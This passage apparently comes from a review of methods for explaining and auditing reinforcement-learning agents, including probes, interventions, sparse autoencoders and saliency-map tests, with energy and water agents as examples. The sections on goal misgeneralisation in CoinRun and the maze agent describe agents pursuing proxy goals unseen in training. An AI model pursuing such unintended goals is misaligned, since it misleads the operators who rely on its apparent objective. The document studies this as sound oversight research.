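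The score misses behaviour that serves both objectives. A four-legged robot had to travel east and north, and when the two objectives had equal weights, one of its clusters was fast diagonal movement. Removing that cluster reduced the two returns by 14% and 13%, but the score was only 0.004 because these changes almost cancelled out. The published scores are also hard to compare between robots because those for the running robot omit the weights. Including them would halve its highest score from 0.488 to 0.244, below the swimming robot's 0.363.

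A larger problem is that the copies may not behave like the expert. With equal weights, the swimming robot's expert had a distance return of 129.9, but the copy trained on all the segments had only 100.2. Leaving out one cluster raised this to 125.9. The tables give one figure per copy and no range over repeated training, so some of the apparent effects may be due to chance. The results also describe new policies rather than the existing one, as they do when an agent is retrained without one of its inputs.

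For a storage agent with a simulator, a more direct test would be to keep the agent and block the habit. The investigator could prevent a reservoir agent from lowering the water before the wet season, let it act freely otherwise, and compare flood damage and income with and without the block over the same years. This requires no copies of the agent, and any difference comes from the agent the operator uses.

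### Rare events and untested weather

Clips, graphs and failure searches can only use recorded situations. If a dangerous state has a 1% chance of appearing in each simulated run, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 runs will contain it. HIGHLIGHTS then cannot select it, however large its Q-value gap would be. Similarly, most test weeks in the Belgian market would contain no price above €1,000.

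A record without failures is also weaker evidence than it may appear. If an agent handles ten randomly chosen storms without flooding, its true failure rate in such storms could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it handles 50 without flooding, the limit falls to about 6%. Neither figure applies to kinds of storm that the test did not include, such as two cloudbursts in one day when every test storm had a single peak.

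When a summary includes a rare event, viewers may give it too much weight. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent by a single incident, and they recommend showing how likely each situation is. A clip of a flooded street should therefore come with the total number of storms and the number in which the agent flooded the street.

An investigator can add missing conditions to the simulation, for example by starting the heaviest recorded storm with a full tank or repeating it six hours later. The operator needs to know how the agent would respond to such states, even if it never encountered them in training.

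## Looking inside the agent's network

An investigator can simulate only the unusual conditions they think of. Suppose two battery agents receive the price and a tariff label that always matches it, but one agent's network uses the price and the other's uses the label. They act alike in every state that occurs, so their records look the same. A test with a low price and a "peak" label would tell them apart, but only if somebody thought of running it. Examining the networks before the tariff changes can show which input each agent uses.

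### Activations, probes and interventions

An activation is the number that a neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, outputs for a given state. Imagine that the agent that follows the price has just two neurons between its inputs and its output:

neuron A = price + 20 × storage level

neuron B = 1 if the label is "peak", otherwise 0

The output depends only on neuron A. It is "buy" below 50 and "sell" above 70, the same cut-offs as in the slanted tests for the small battery.

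A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from activations. To build one for "peak", the investigator records the activations in many states, notes the label each time and fits a simple classifier. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score and picks the highest:

score of k = w_k · h

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w_k* is a list of weights, one for each activation. This probe would recognise peak hours perfectly by reading neuron B, which the agent ignores. An accurate probe therefore shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it.

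An intervention tests whether the network uses an activation to choose its action. The investigator changes the activation, lets the network finish its calculation and checks whether the action changes. For example, when the agent has one unit in store and the price is 20, neuron A's activation is 40 and the agent buys. Setting A to 80 makes the agent sell, while switching neuron B from 0 to 1 has no effect.

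*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, warns that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes could reconstruct the board from the trained network's activations but not from those of a network with random weights, so the information came from training.

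Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may push activations to values that never occur in operation. The agent's response is then poor evidence of its normal behaviour, as is its response to an impossible input such as a sunny midnight.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent trained only by trial and error plans its moves. Its designers had given it no model of the game to look ahead with.

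The agent's network has three layers, each with a memory arranged like the board. Every square of the 8 × 8 board has 32 activations in each layer, and the network runs through its layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues chose two concepts for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

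Each concept has five possible values for a square: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes far outperformed similar probes that were given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations to a probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square in that square's activations.

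The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent seemed to replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately.

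Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. For a given square, they added the probe's weights for one answer to the activations there:

new activations = old activations + w_k

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added vectors for "never" along the short route and for an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

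| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. Any strong disturbance on the short route may cause part of the effect, since an agent that avoids it and still solves the level has to go the other way. The box results in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

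Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through early training. The better the probes predicted its moves, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think. This fits the planning explanation but is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together during training.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another network with the same design. The researchers found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's memory grid has 96 layers, called channels, each with one activation per square, and the researchers inspected every channel by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there. Others mark the next action or the positions of objects,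 and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their short-term content. Erasing the path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased just 37 of them, chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%.

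They then edited activations at 10,000 recorded steps to make the agent take a different action:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 99–100% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Activations chosen by a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations chosen by an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour rather than one that causes it, because the probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement strongly support this. For box movement, the gap is under four percentage points, about the size of the uncertainty, so the probe had found much of what the network uses. The near-perfect score for the next-action channels is weak evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the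 output.

With the channels labelled, the researchers could read the planning procedure from the weights that connect them:

1. Weights that respond to the picture activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue.
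3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Another path can then take its place.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several of these steps by disabling them. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. For this test, they replaced the output layer, which only fits the original board size, with a small probe.

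The procedure also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter route. The agent tends to choose the first route that connects a box with a target, and a short route usually connects first. The path activations do not record length, though an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour might think it compares lengths, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

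The account is unusually complete for a network of this size, though still partial. It describes one network in detail, and the researchers found the main mechanisms in four others. The network's memory is laid out like the board, which made the analysis easier because a person can recognise a route at a glance.

### Goals that separate after training

Sokoban's reward leaves little doubt about the agent's goal. In other tasks, pursuing either of two goals can earn the same reward throughout training but lead to different behavior later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin brings a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still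 avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage. A battery agent that has learned a timetable instead of how to respond to prices would fail in a similar way after a tariff change.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

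Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's value network, which hardly responded to the coin and gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level. When they made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, instead of staying where its value estimates were highest. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have been wrong about where it was heading, even though the estimates had guided its training.

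In an early case, researchers located such a goal inside the policy of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent from the same project, trained with the cheese always in a small area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the route predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the choice was partly systematic. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

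About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with something else that affects the agent slightly.

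The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding that difference did not make the agent more likely to do so.

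Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. The results would also fit a rule such as "go to the top right unless cheese is near", and the edits do not show which description is right. They do show that the cheese affects the route through particular activations, which researchers could not learn from the agent's routes alone.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a similar effect in an agent that learns to reach any goal it is given. When the researchers gave one patch of a room the same internal representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal.

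### Sparse autoencoders

People could recognise by eye what some channels in the maze and Sokoban networks represented. But in many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each quantity is spread over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several quantities.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that converts a layer's activations *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, called features, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

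loss = squared error in rebuilding h + β × sum of the features

where the features cannot be negative and *β* sets how strongly to favour small ones. The second term leaves only a few features active in any state, which makes each one more likely to stand for a single thing. The investigator looks at the states in which a feature is active and gives it a name.

Researchers have applied the method to several kinds of policy. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) used it on robots that receive camera images and written instructions. Many such robots learn from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the method works the same way. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 attempts by one such robot policy and looked for features that correlated with success or failure. With that many features,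 some could correlate by chance, so a promising one needs checking on new attempts.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a third term to the loss, which rewards features that help predict the agent's action. This term steers the method towards information relevant to behaviour, but it also partly builds in a link between the features and the actions. Only an intervention can show whether the agent itself relies on the features.

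*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot's policy need not contain cleanly separated concepts. The policy's features are also harder to check than a language model's, because the policy outputs motor commands. A language model outputs words, so investigators can translate its intermediate activations into words.

### Batteries and reservoirs

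No study seems to have used probes, interventions or sparse autoencoders on an agent that controls energy or water. Network size is not the obstacle, because these agents can be small. The maze network has 3.5 million weights, whereas the simulated battery agent in *Arbitrage of Energy Storage in Electricity Markets with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a policy network with two inner layers of 128 and 32 neurons. One version of the agent also received a hidden state, a running summary computed by a smoothing filter and a recurrent network of 16 neurons. Adding it raised three-month profit from $10,942 to $13,892. The summary evidently contained useful information, perhaps a price trend or the time of day.

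A natural concept to look for is the marginal value of storage, which is how much the expected return changes with the storage level. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) shows mathematically that the memory of some recurrent policies can track how the expected return changes with each part of the state. The paper's experiments used an extra training term that pushes the memory towards these values, so a battery agent trained without that term may not hold them in the same form.

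An investigator could fit a probe for the marginal value, compare it with a probe that sees only the agent's inputs, and then edit the activations. In the small battery example, an agent with one unit in store should buy at any price up to 26.5, the value of a second unit. If an edit raises the encoded value by 10, the agent should buy at any price up to 36.5. A shift of that size would be much stronger evidence that the agent uses the marginal value than a change of action alone, which almost any large edit might cause.

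Daily routines would complicate the search. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the memories of fully trained recurrent policies consistently settle into cycles as the agents operate. A battery agent's memory could cycle because it follows the time of day, the price or the agent's own charging. To tell these apart, the investigator would have to vary the price pattern while keeping the hours the same.

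### What inspection requires

All of these methods need access to the network's activations, and tracing a mechanism as Taufeeque and colleagues did also needs the weights. Outsiders therefore can't use these methods on a network that its vendor keeps secret. The findings are also specific to one trained network. De Somer and colleagues tested a hot-water controller that retrained every hour, so a hand-labelled list of its neurons could be out of date before anyone finished it.

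Probes also require someone to choose the concepts beforehand, and the results depend heavily on that choice. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban question without Bush and colleagues' results. Their system recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. It was better at finding concepts with probes than at using them in interventions, and it missed that the agent plans from both ends. Other AI systems recovered 6% to 19% of the findings, apparently in part because they chose unsuitable concepts early on. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require choosing concepts beforehand, but people still have to interpret its features and can misread them.

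*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of network internals concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers have begun to go beyond such tasks. For instance, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover maps and multi-step plans from language models moving through grid worlds. But in a grid world, a researcher can draw a decoded plan on the grid and see whether it makes sense. A reservoir agent's plan for the coming season could not be drawn this way, and the researcher would have to decide what it should look like before searching for it.

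## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

An explanation can fail because it doesn't match the policy or because it doesn't help people understand the policy. A complete list of a network's weights is accurate but useless to an operator. An operator can easily understand "the agent charges the battery when power is cheap", but that explanation is wrong if the agent actually charges at set times of day. Researchers therefore need separate tests for how well an explanation matches the agent and what people can do with it.

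Many papers on explainable reinforcement learning include neither a comparison with other methods' explanations nor a user study. Of 238 papers, Saulières counted 55 with such a comparison and 55 with a user study.

### Removing inputs

If an attribution ranks price first, removing the price should change the agent's output more than removing a low-ranked input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions of this test:

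comprehensiveness = output with all inputs − output without the top inputs

sufficiency = output with all inputs − output with only the top inputs

If the attribution is accurate, the first number should be large and the second small. Some researchers also check that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing it doesn't show whether they credit the right inputs.

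Removal tests can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose the small battery's agent also receives the tariff label and, with one unit stored, buys if the price is 20 or the label is "off-peak". If only the price or only the label is changed, the agent still buys. Testing one input at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the action. Each test also creates a state that never occurs, in which the price and label don't match.

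Different attributions can also pass the same test equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three attribution methods on networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the point on the map that one method ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. The other two methods came within two percentage points of that rate on average, but the three methods highlighted different groups of inputs.

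Another check is to repeat the test on a network with random weights. In the routing study, disturbing the top-ranked point changed 47% to 49% of the trained networks' decisions, compared with 12% to 27% for random networks. A 2018 study of image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the attribution methods they tested fully passed. The others produced similar pictures whether the classifier had been trained properly, had random weights or had learned from random labels.

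A method that fails this check is not always bad. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result. If an image contains only one object, any method is likely to highlight it, whatever the network has learned. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the answer, two methods highlighted that object for trained networks and gave visibly different results for random ones. A battery agent poses the same problem if price is the only input that varies much.

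### Predicting actions in new states

An accurate explanation should let a reader predict what the agent does in states that the investigator did not use to produce the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates this test in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads a written explanation of an agent and predicts the agent's decision in an unseen state. The benchmark has three agents with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, another collects as many items as possible, and the third loses reward for attacking monsters. These differences make general knowledge of the game less helpful, since a reader who assumes that every player fights monsters will be wrong about the third agent.

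A high score can still come from guessing that a mostly idle agent always idles. A fairer score is the share of the remaining errors that the explanation removes:

skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the simple guess) / (1 − accuracy of the simple guess)

If the simple guess is right 90% of the time, an explanation with 92% accuracy has a skill of only 0.2. The same formula works if the simple guess comes from a person or language model that has not seen the explanation.

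New states also help little if rival explanations predict the same behavior in them. For example, "the agent follows the price" and "the agent follows the clock" give the same predictions in every week with the usual tariff. A test can only tell them apart if it includes an evening when the price is low or a night when it is high.

### Saliency maps and interventions

A saliency map is a kind of attribution that marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers have often used these maps to explain agents that play Atari games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and one of those experiments just collected more maps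 from other games. Some claims were untestable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommended stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. Each claim would name the salient objects, the representation they suggest the agent has learned, and the behaviour that representation leads to. They then tested three claims of their own. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which produces pictures the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game, for example by moving an object, and had the game draw the new picture.

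In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the tunnel, suggesting that the agent aimed at it. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on the left and strengthened on the right, and it also changed when they mirrored the whole scene. The tunnel's location evidently mattered, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, because the experiment measured only the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball.

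In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers reset the score repeatedly, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced what the agent earned by varying amounts, often because it died earlier, but the highlighting hardly changed. The map therefore correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how.

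The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches nearby enemies, because they seemed to be highlighted more. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and highlighting was weak, and it was positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the effect on highlighting was close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory, because the maps can suggest a hypothesis but testing it requires other evidence. Their tests covered two games and agents trained with a single algorithm, so the results show that explanations based on these maps can fail but not how often.

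Later work has evaluated saliency maps more systematically. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared maps from trained and randomised networks in 1,000 states per game. But *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes researchers' use of the maps as mainly exploratory, and cites only two systematic quantitative analyses of them. One found that agents' maps became more like human gaze during training, and that this was associated with better play. This is evidence about learning, but it does not show that the maps are accurate, because an agent may not use the same information as a person.

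Interventions can mislead when they change more than the investigator intended. Raising the inflow in a reservoir simulator also raises the water level, so an agent that then releases more water could be responding to either. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because earlier changes may affect later actions.

### Agents with a known rule

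The most direct test is to explain a system whose workings are already known, such as the small battery. The investigator still has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer, because the marginal and conditional Shapley values differ for the unused tariff label.

Simple rules are also too easy a test. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the systems researchers understand completely are mostly trivial, while complex systems have no known answer to check an explanation against. They therefore rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software, including its processor, memory and graphics chip. The rebuilt console's memory and screen matched those of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 supported games. It also provides gradients, so researchers can apply modern attribution methods to a complex machine and compare the results with its known design.

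The idea follows a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated their system with one qualitative example, which traces the joystick's effect on the screen. The system's known mechanism is also a console's, so a method that explains it correctly may still fail on a trained policy.

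Training an agent with a known reward is easier, but knowing the reward is not enough to tell what rule the agent learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to ignore it.

### Do explanations help people?

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends testing explanations by giving people tasks with correct answers. Participants can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or find a change to the state that would alter its action. But the next action may be easy to guess and may reveal little about a long plan, and testing whether people can identify goals requires several agents trained for different purposes. The explanation must not contain the answer to the task.

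In an early study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match maps of important objects to the right game scenes. But they predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour no better with the maps than with plain screenshots.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger study with 124 participants who had not studied AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose what to attack. One group saw only the game and score. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, or both. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, then described how it worked.

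People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), and the difference accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual scores. Across all groups, the benefit of reward bars was also significant (p = 0.012), but the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three decisions, the group given both explanations did worst and the group given neither did best. Some people given both tried to take everything into account and ran out of time. That group exceeded the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

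The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training. Only eight participants noticed the fault. All eight had seen the bars, but most participants who saw the bars missed it.

### Confidence and measured understanding

Testing what people learned from an explanation is a better way to evaluate it than asking their opinion of it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 participants to identify the agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. Each kind received 400 answers, and random guessing would be right 25% of the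 time.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, but they did little better than guessing with it. They gave the expected rewards the lowest rating, although these led to the second-best results. With saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about three-quarters of those were wrong.

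Accuracy differed greatly between goals, which the averages don't show. Expected rewards worked well for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, with 50.5% correct, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Some correct answers also reflect what people assume about players. With descriptions of the next action, participants correctly identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 36% of all answers. A group that saw the game without explanations would have been a better comparison than random guessing.

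In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent and then saw how its behaviour had changed. Those who saw the situation they had commented on were most likely to say that the explanation showed the effect of their feedback. But the agents scored highest when participants saw situations selected to show a clear contrast. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

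Ratings and performance can also agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new explanation of how several agents divide up tasks helped people answer questions about the agents' behaviour better than an older method did. People also rated it higher, and those ratings are credible because their answers improved too.

### ReShap

*ReShap* includes a performance comparison and a user study. The method records 1,000 episodes of an agent's play, calculates Shapley values and fits three kinds of readable copy: a decision tree, a linear formula and a logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the agent's, leaving out agents that always took the same action.

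| Game | Agent | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The linear formula fails because it treats the actions' numeric labels as quantities, as if action 8 were twice action 4. Trees work well in the two Atari games but lose much of the return in LunarLander. These figures measure how well the copies play, which can differ from how closely they match the agent, as with other surrogates.

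In the user study, 50 participants used a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man to work out which action it gives in four states. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree. The paper concludes that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but the study is weak evidence for this. The paper describes no comparison group, and participants could follow the tree's branches correctly without understanding the agent. The branches test numbered features that a network extracted from the screen, such as "feature 13", and the meanings of these features are unknown.

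The participants also probably saw a different tree from the published one. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts by testing feature 13, so nobody could use it to answer them. The values fit the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier version of the work, which had 30 participants. The researchers fitted that tree to 36 selected points instead of the full record of play. The newer paper shows only three levels of its tree, but the return figures come from the full tree. The study therefore does not show that people can understand the copies that performed well.

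### Plausible stories

Researchers often don't test an explanation that matches an expert's expectations, but they look for errors when an explanation surprises them. Kang and colleagues readily accepted that their battery agent followed human intuitions, whereas Bezold and colleagues doubted the odd ranking of inputs for their barely trained agent. People can also make sense of wrong results, as Beechey and colleagues did with their swapped contributions.

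A match with expectations is weak evidence if the method would have produced the same explanation for a different agent. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that a battery agent follows the price, and otherwise it follows the clock. An explanation method reports "price" for 95% of agents that follow the price, but also for 90% of those that follow the clock. After the method reports "price", the probability that the agent follows it is

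0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.71

The explanation raises the expert's confidence by only one percentage point, even though the method correctly reports "price" for 95% of the agents that follow the price. If it reported "price" for only 10% of the agents that follow the clock, the expert's confidence would rise to 96%. Testing the method only on agents that behave as expected doesn't measure how often it wrongly reports "price".

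High user ratings do not guarantee that an explanation is accurate. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for explanation methods, warns that relying too heavily on human judgement can reward persuasive explanations, because people prefer simple ones. When participants used Towers and colleagues' saliency maps to identify an agent's goal, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, apparently because participants linked the highlighted objects with a different goal.

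### A minimum protocol

A few precautions would catch many of these errors. For a battery agent, they could work as follows:

1. **Write the predictions down first.** Before querying the agent, the investigator records what the explanation predicts and which result would refute it. For example: "With one unit in store and a price of 20, the agent will buy even if the label is 'peak'."
2. **Keep some states for the test.** These should be whole weeks, since neighbouring hours are too similar, plus some states in which rival explanations disagree. The investigator compares the explanation's accuracy with that of a simple guess.
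3. **Train several agents from different random seeds.** The investigator explains each agent separately and tests each explanation on its own agent. Explanations that differ between seeds are not necessarily wrong, because the agents may have learned different policies.
4. **Explain an untrained agent.** If the method produces the same explanation for a network with random weights, the explanation probably reflects the data or the method more than the training.
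5. **Plant a fault.** A colleague trains some of the agents to follow the clock instead of the price, without telling the investigator which ones. The investigator has to identify them and describe the fault.

The planted fault makes it possible to measure an error rate, which a test on normal agents does not provide. The fault should not reduce profit under the usual tariff, because the investigator could then detect it from the accounts. The test also needs enough agents to make a lucky guess unlikely. If the investigator knows that three of six agents have the fault, a random guess has a one in 20 chance of identifying all three. With four of eight, the chance falls to one in 70.

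To test whether the explanation helps operators, the investigator can give it to one randomly chosen group and give another group only the operating records. Both groups then predict the agent's actions in new states and look for the planted fault. If the explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, a study needs about 170 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so asking each operator more questions only partly makes up for having few operators.

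## The case for explanation when an agent controls physical resources

Testing an explanation takes a lot of work, and for an agent that plays a video game, a good score may be enough. The argument for doing more when an agent runs a chiller, a battery or a reservoir usually rests on five claims:

1. Nobody can undo some physical errors.
2. Dangerous states are rare in the data, so good average performance is weak evidence about them.
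3. Agents often train in simulators that differ from the real plant.
4. Operators have to know when to take over.
5. Operators owe reasons to the people whose water, heat or power the agent controls.

Together, these claims support gathering good evidence about the agent's behaviour. But tests might also provide that evidence, and strict limits or a simpler controller might reduce the need for it. Agents already running on real equipment help show how much an explanation adds.

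### Agents on real equipment

Cooling is the application with the longest record. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, which operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the best action within its safety limits. It improved cooling efficiency over past operation by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months.

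*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the algorithm in Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the label some support. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-services company Trane, describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one.

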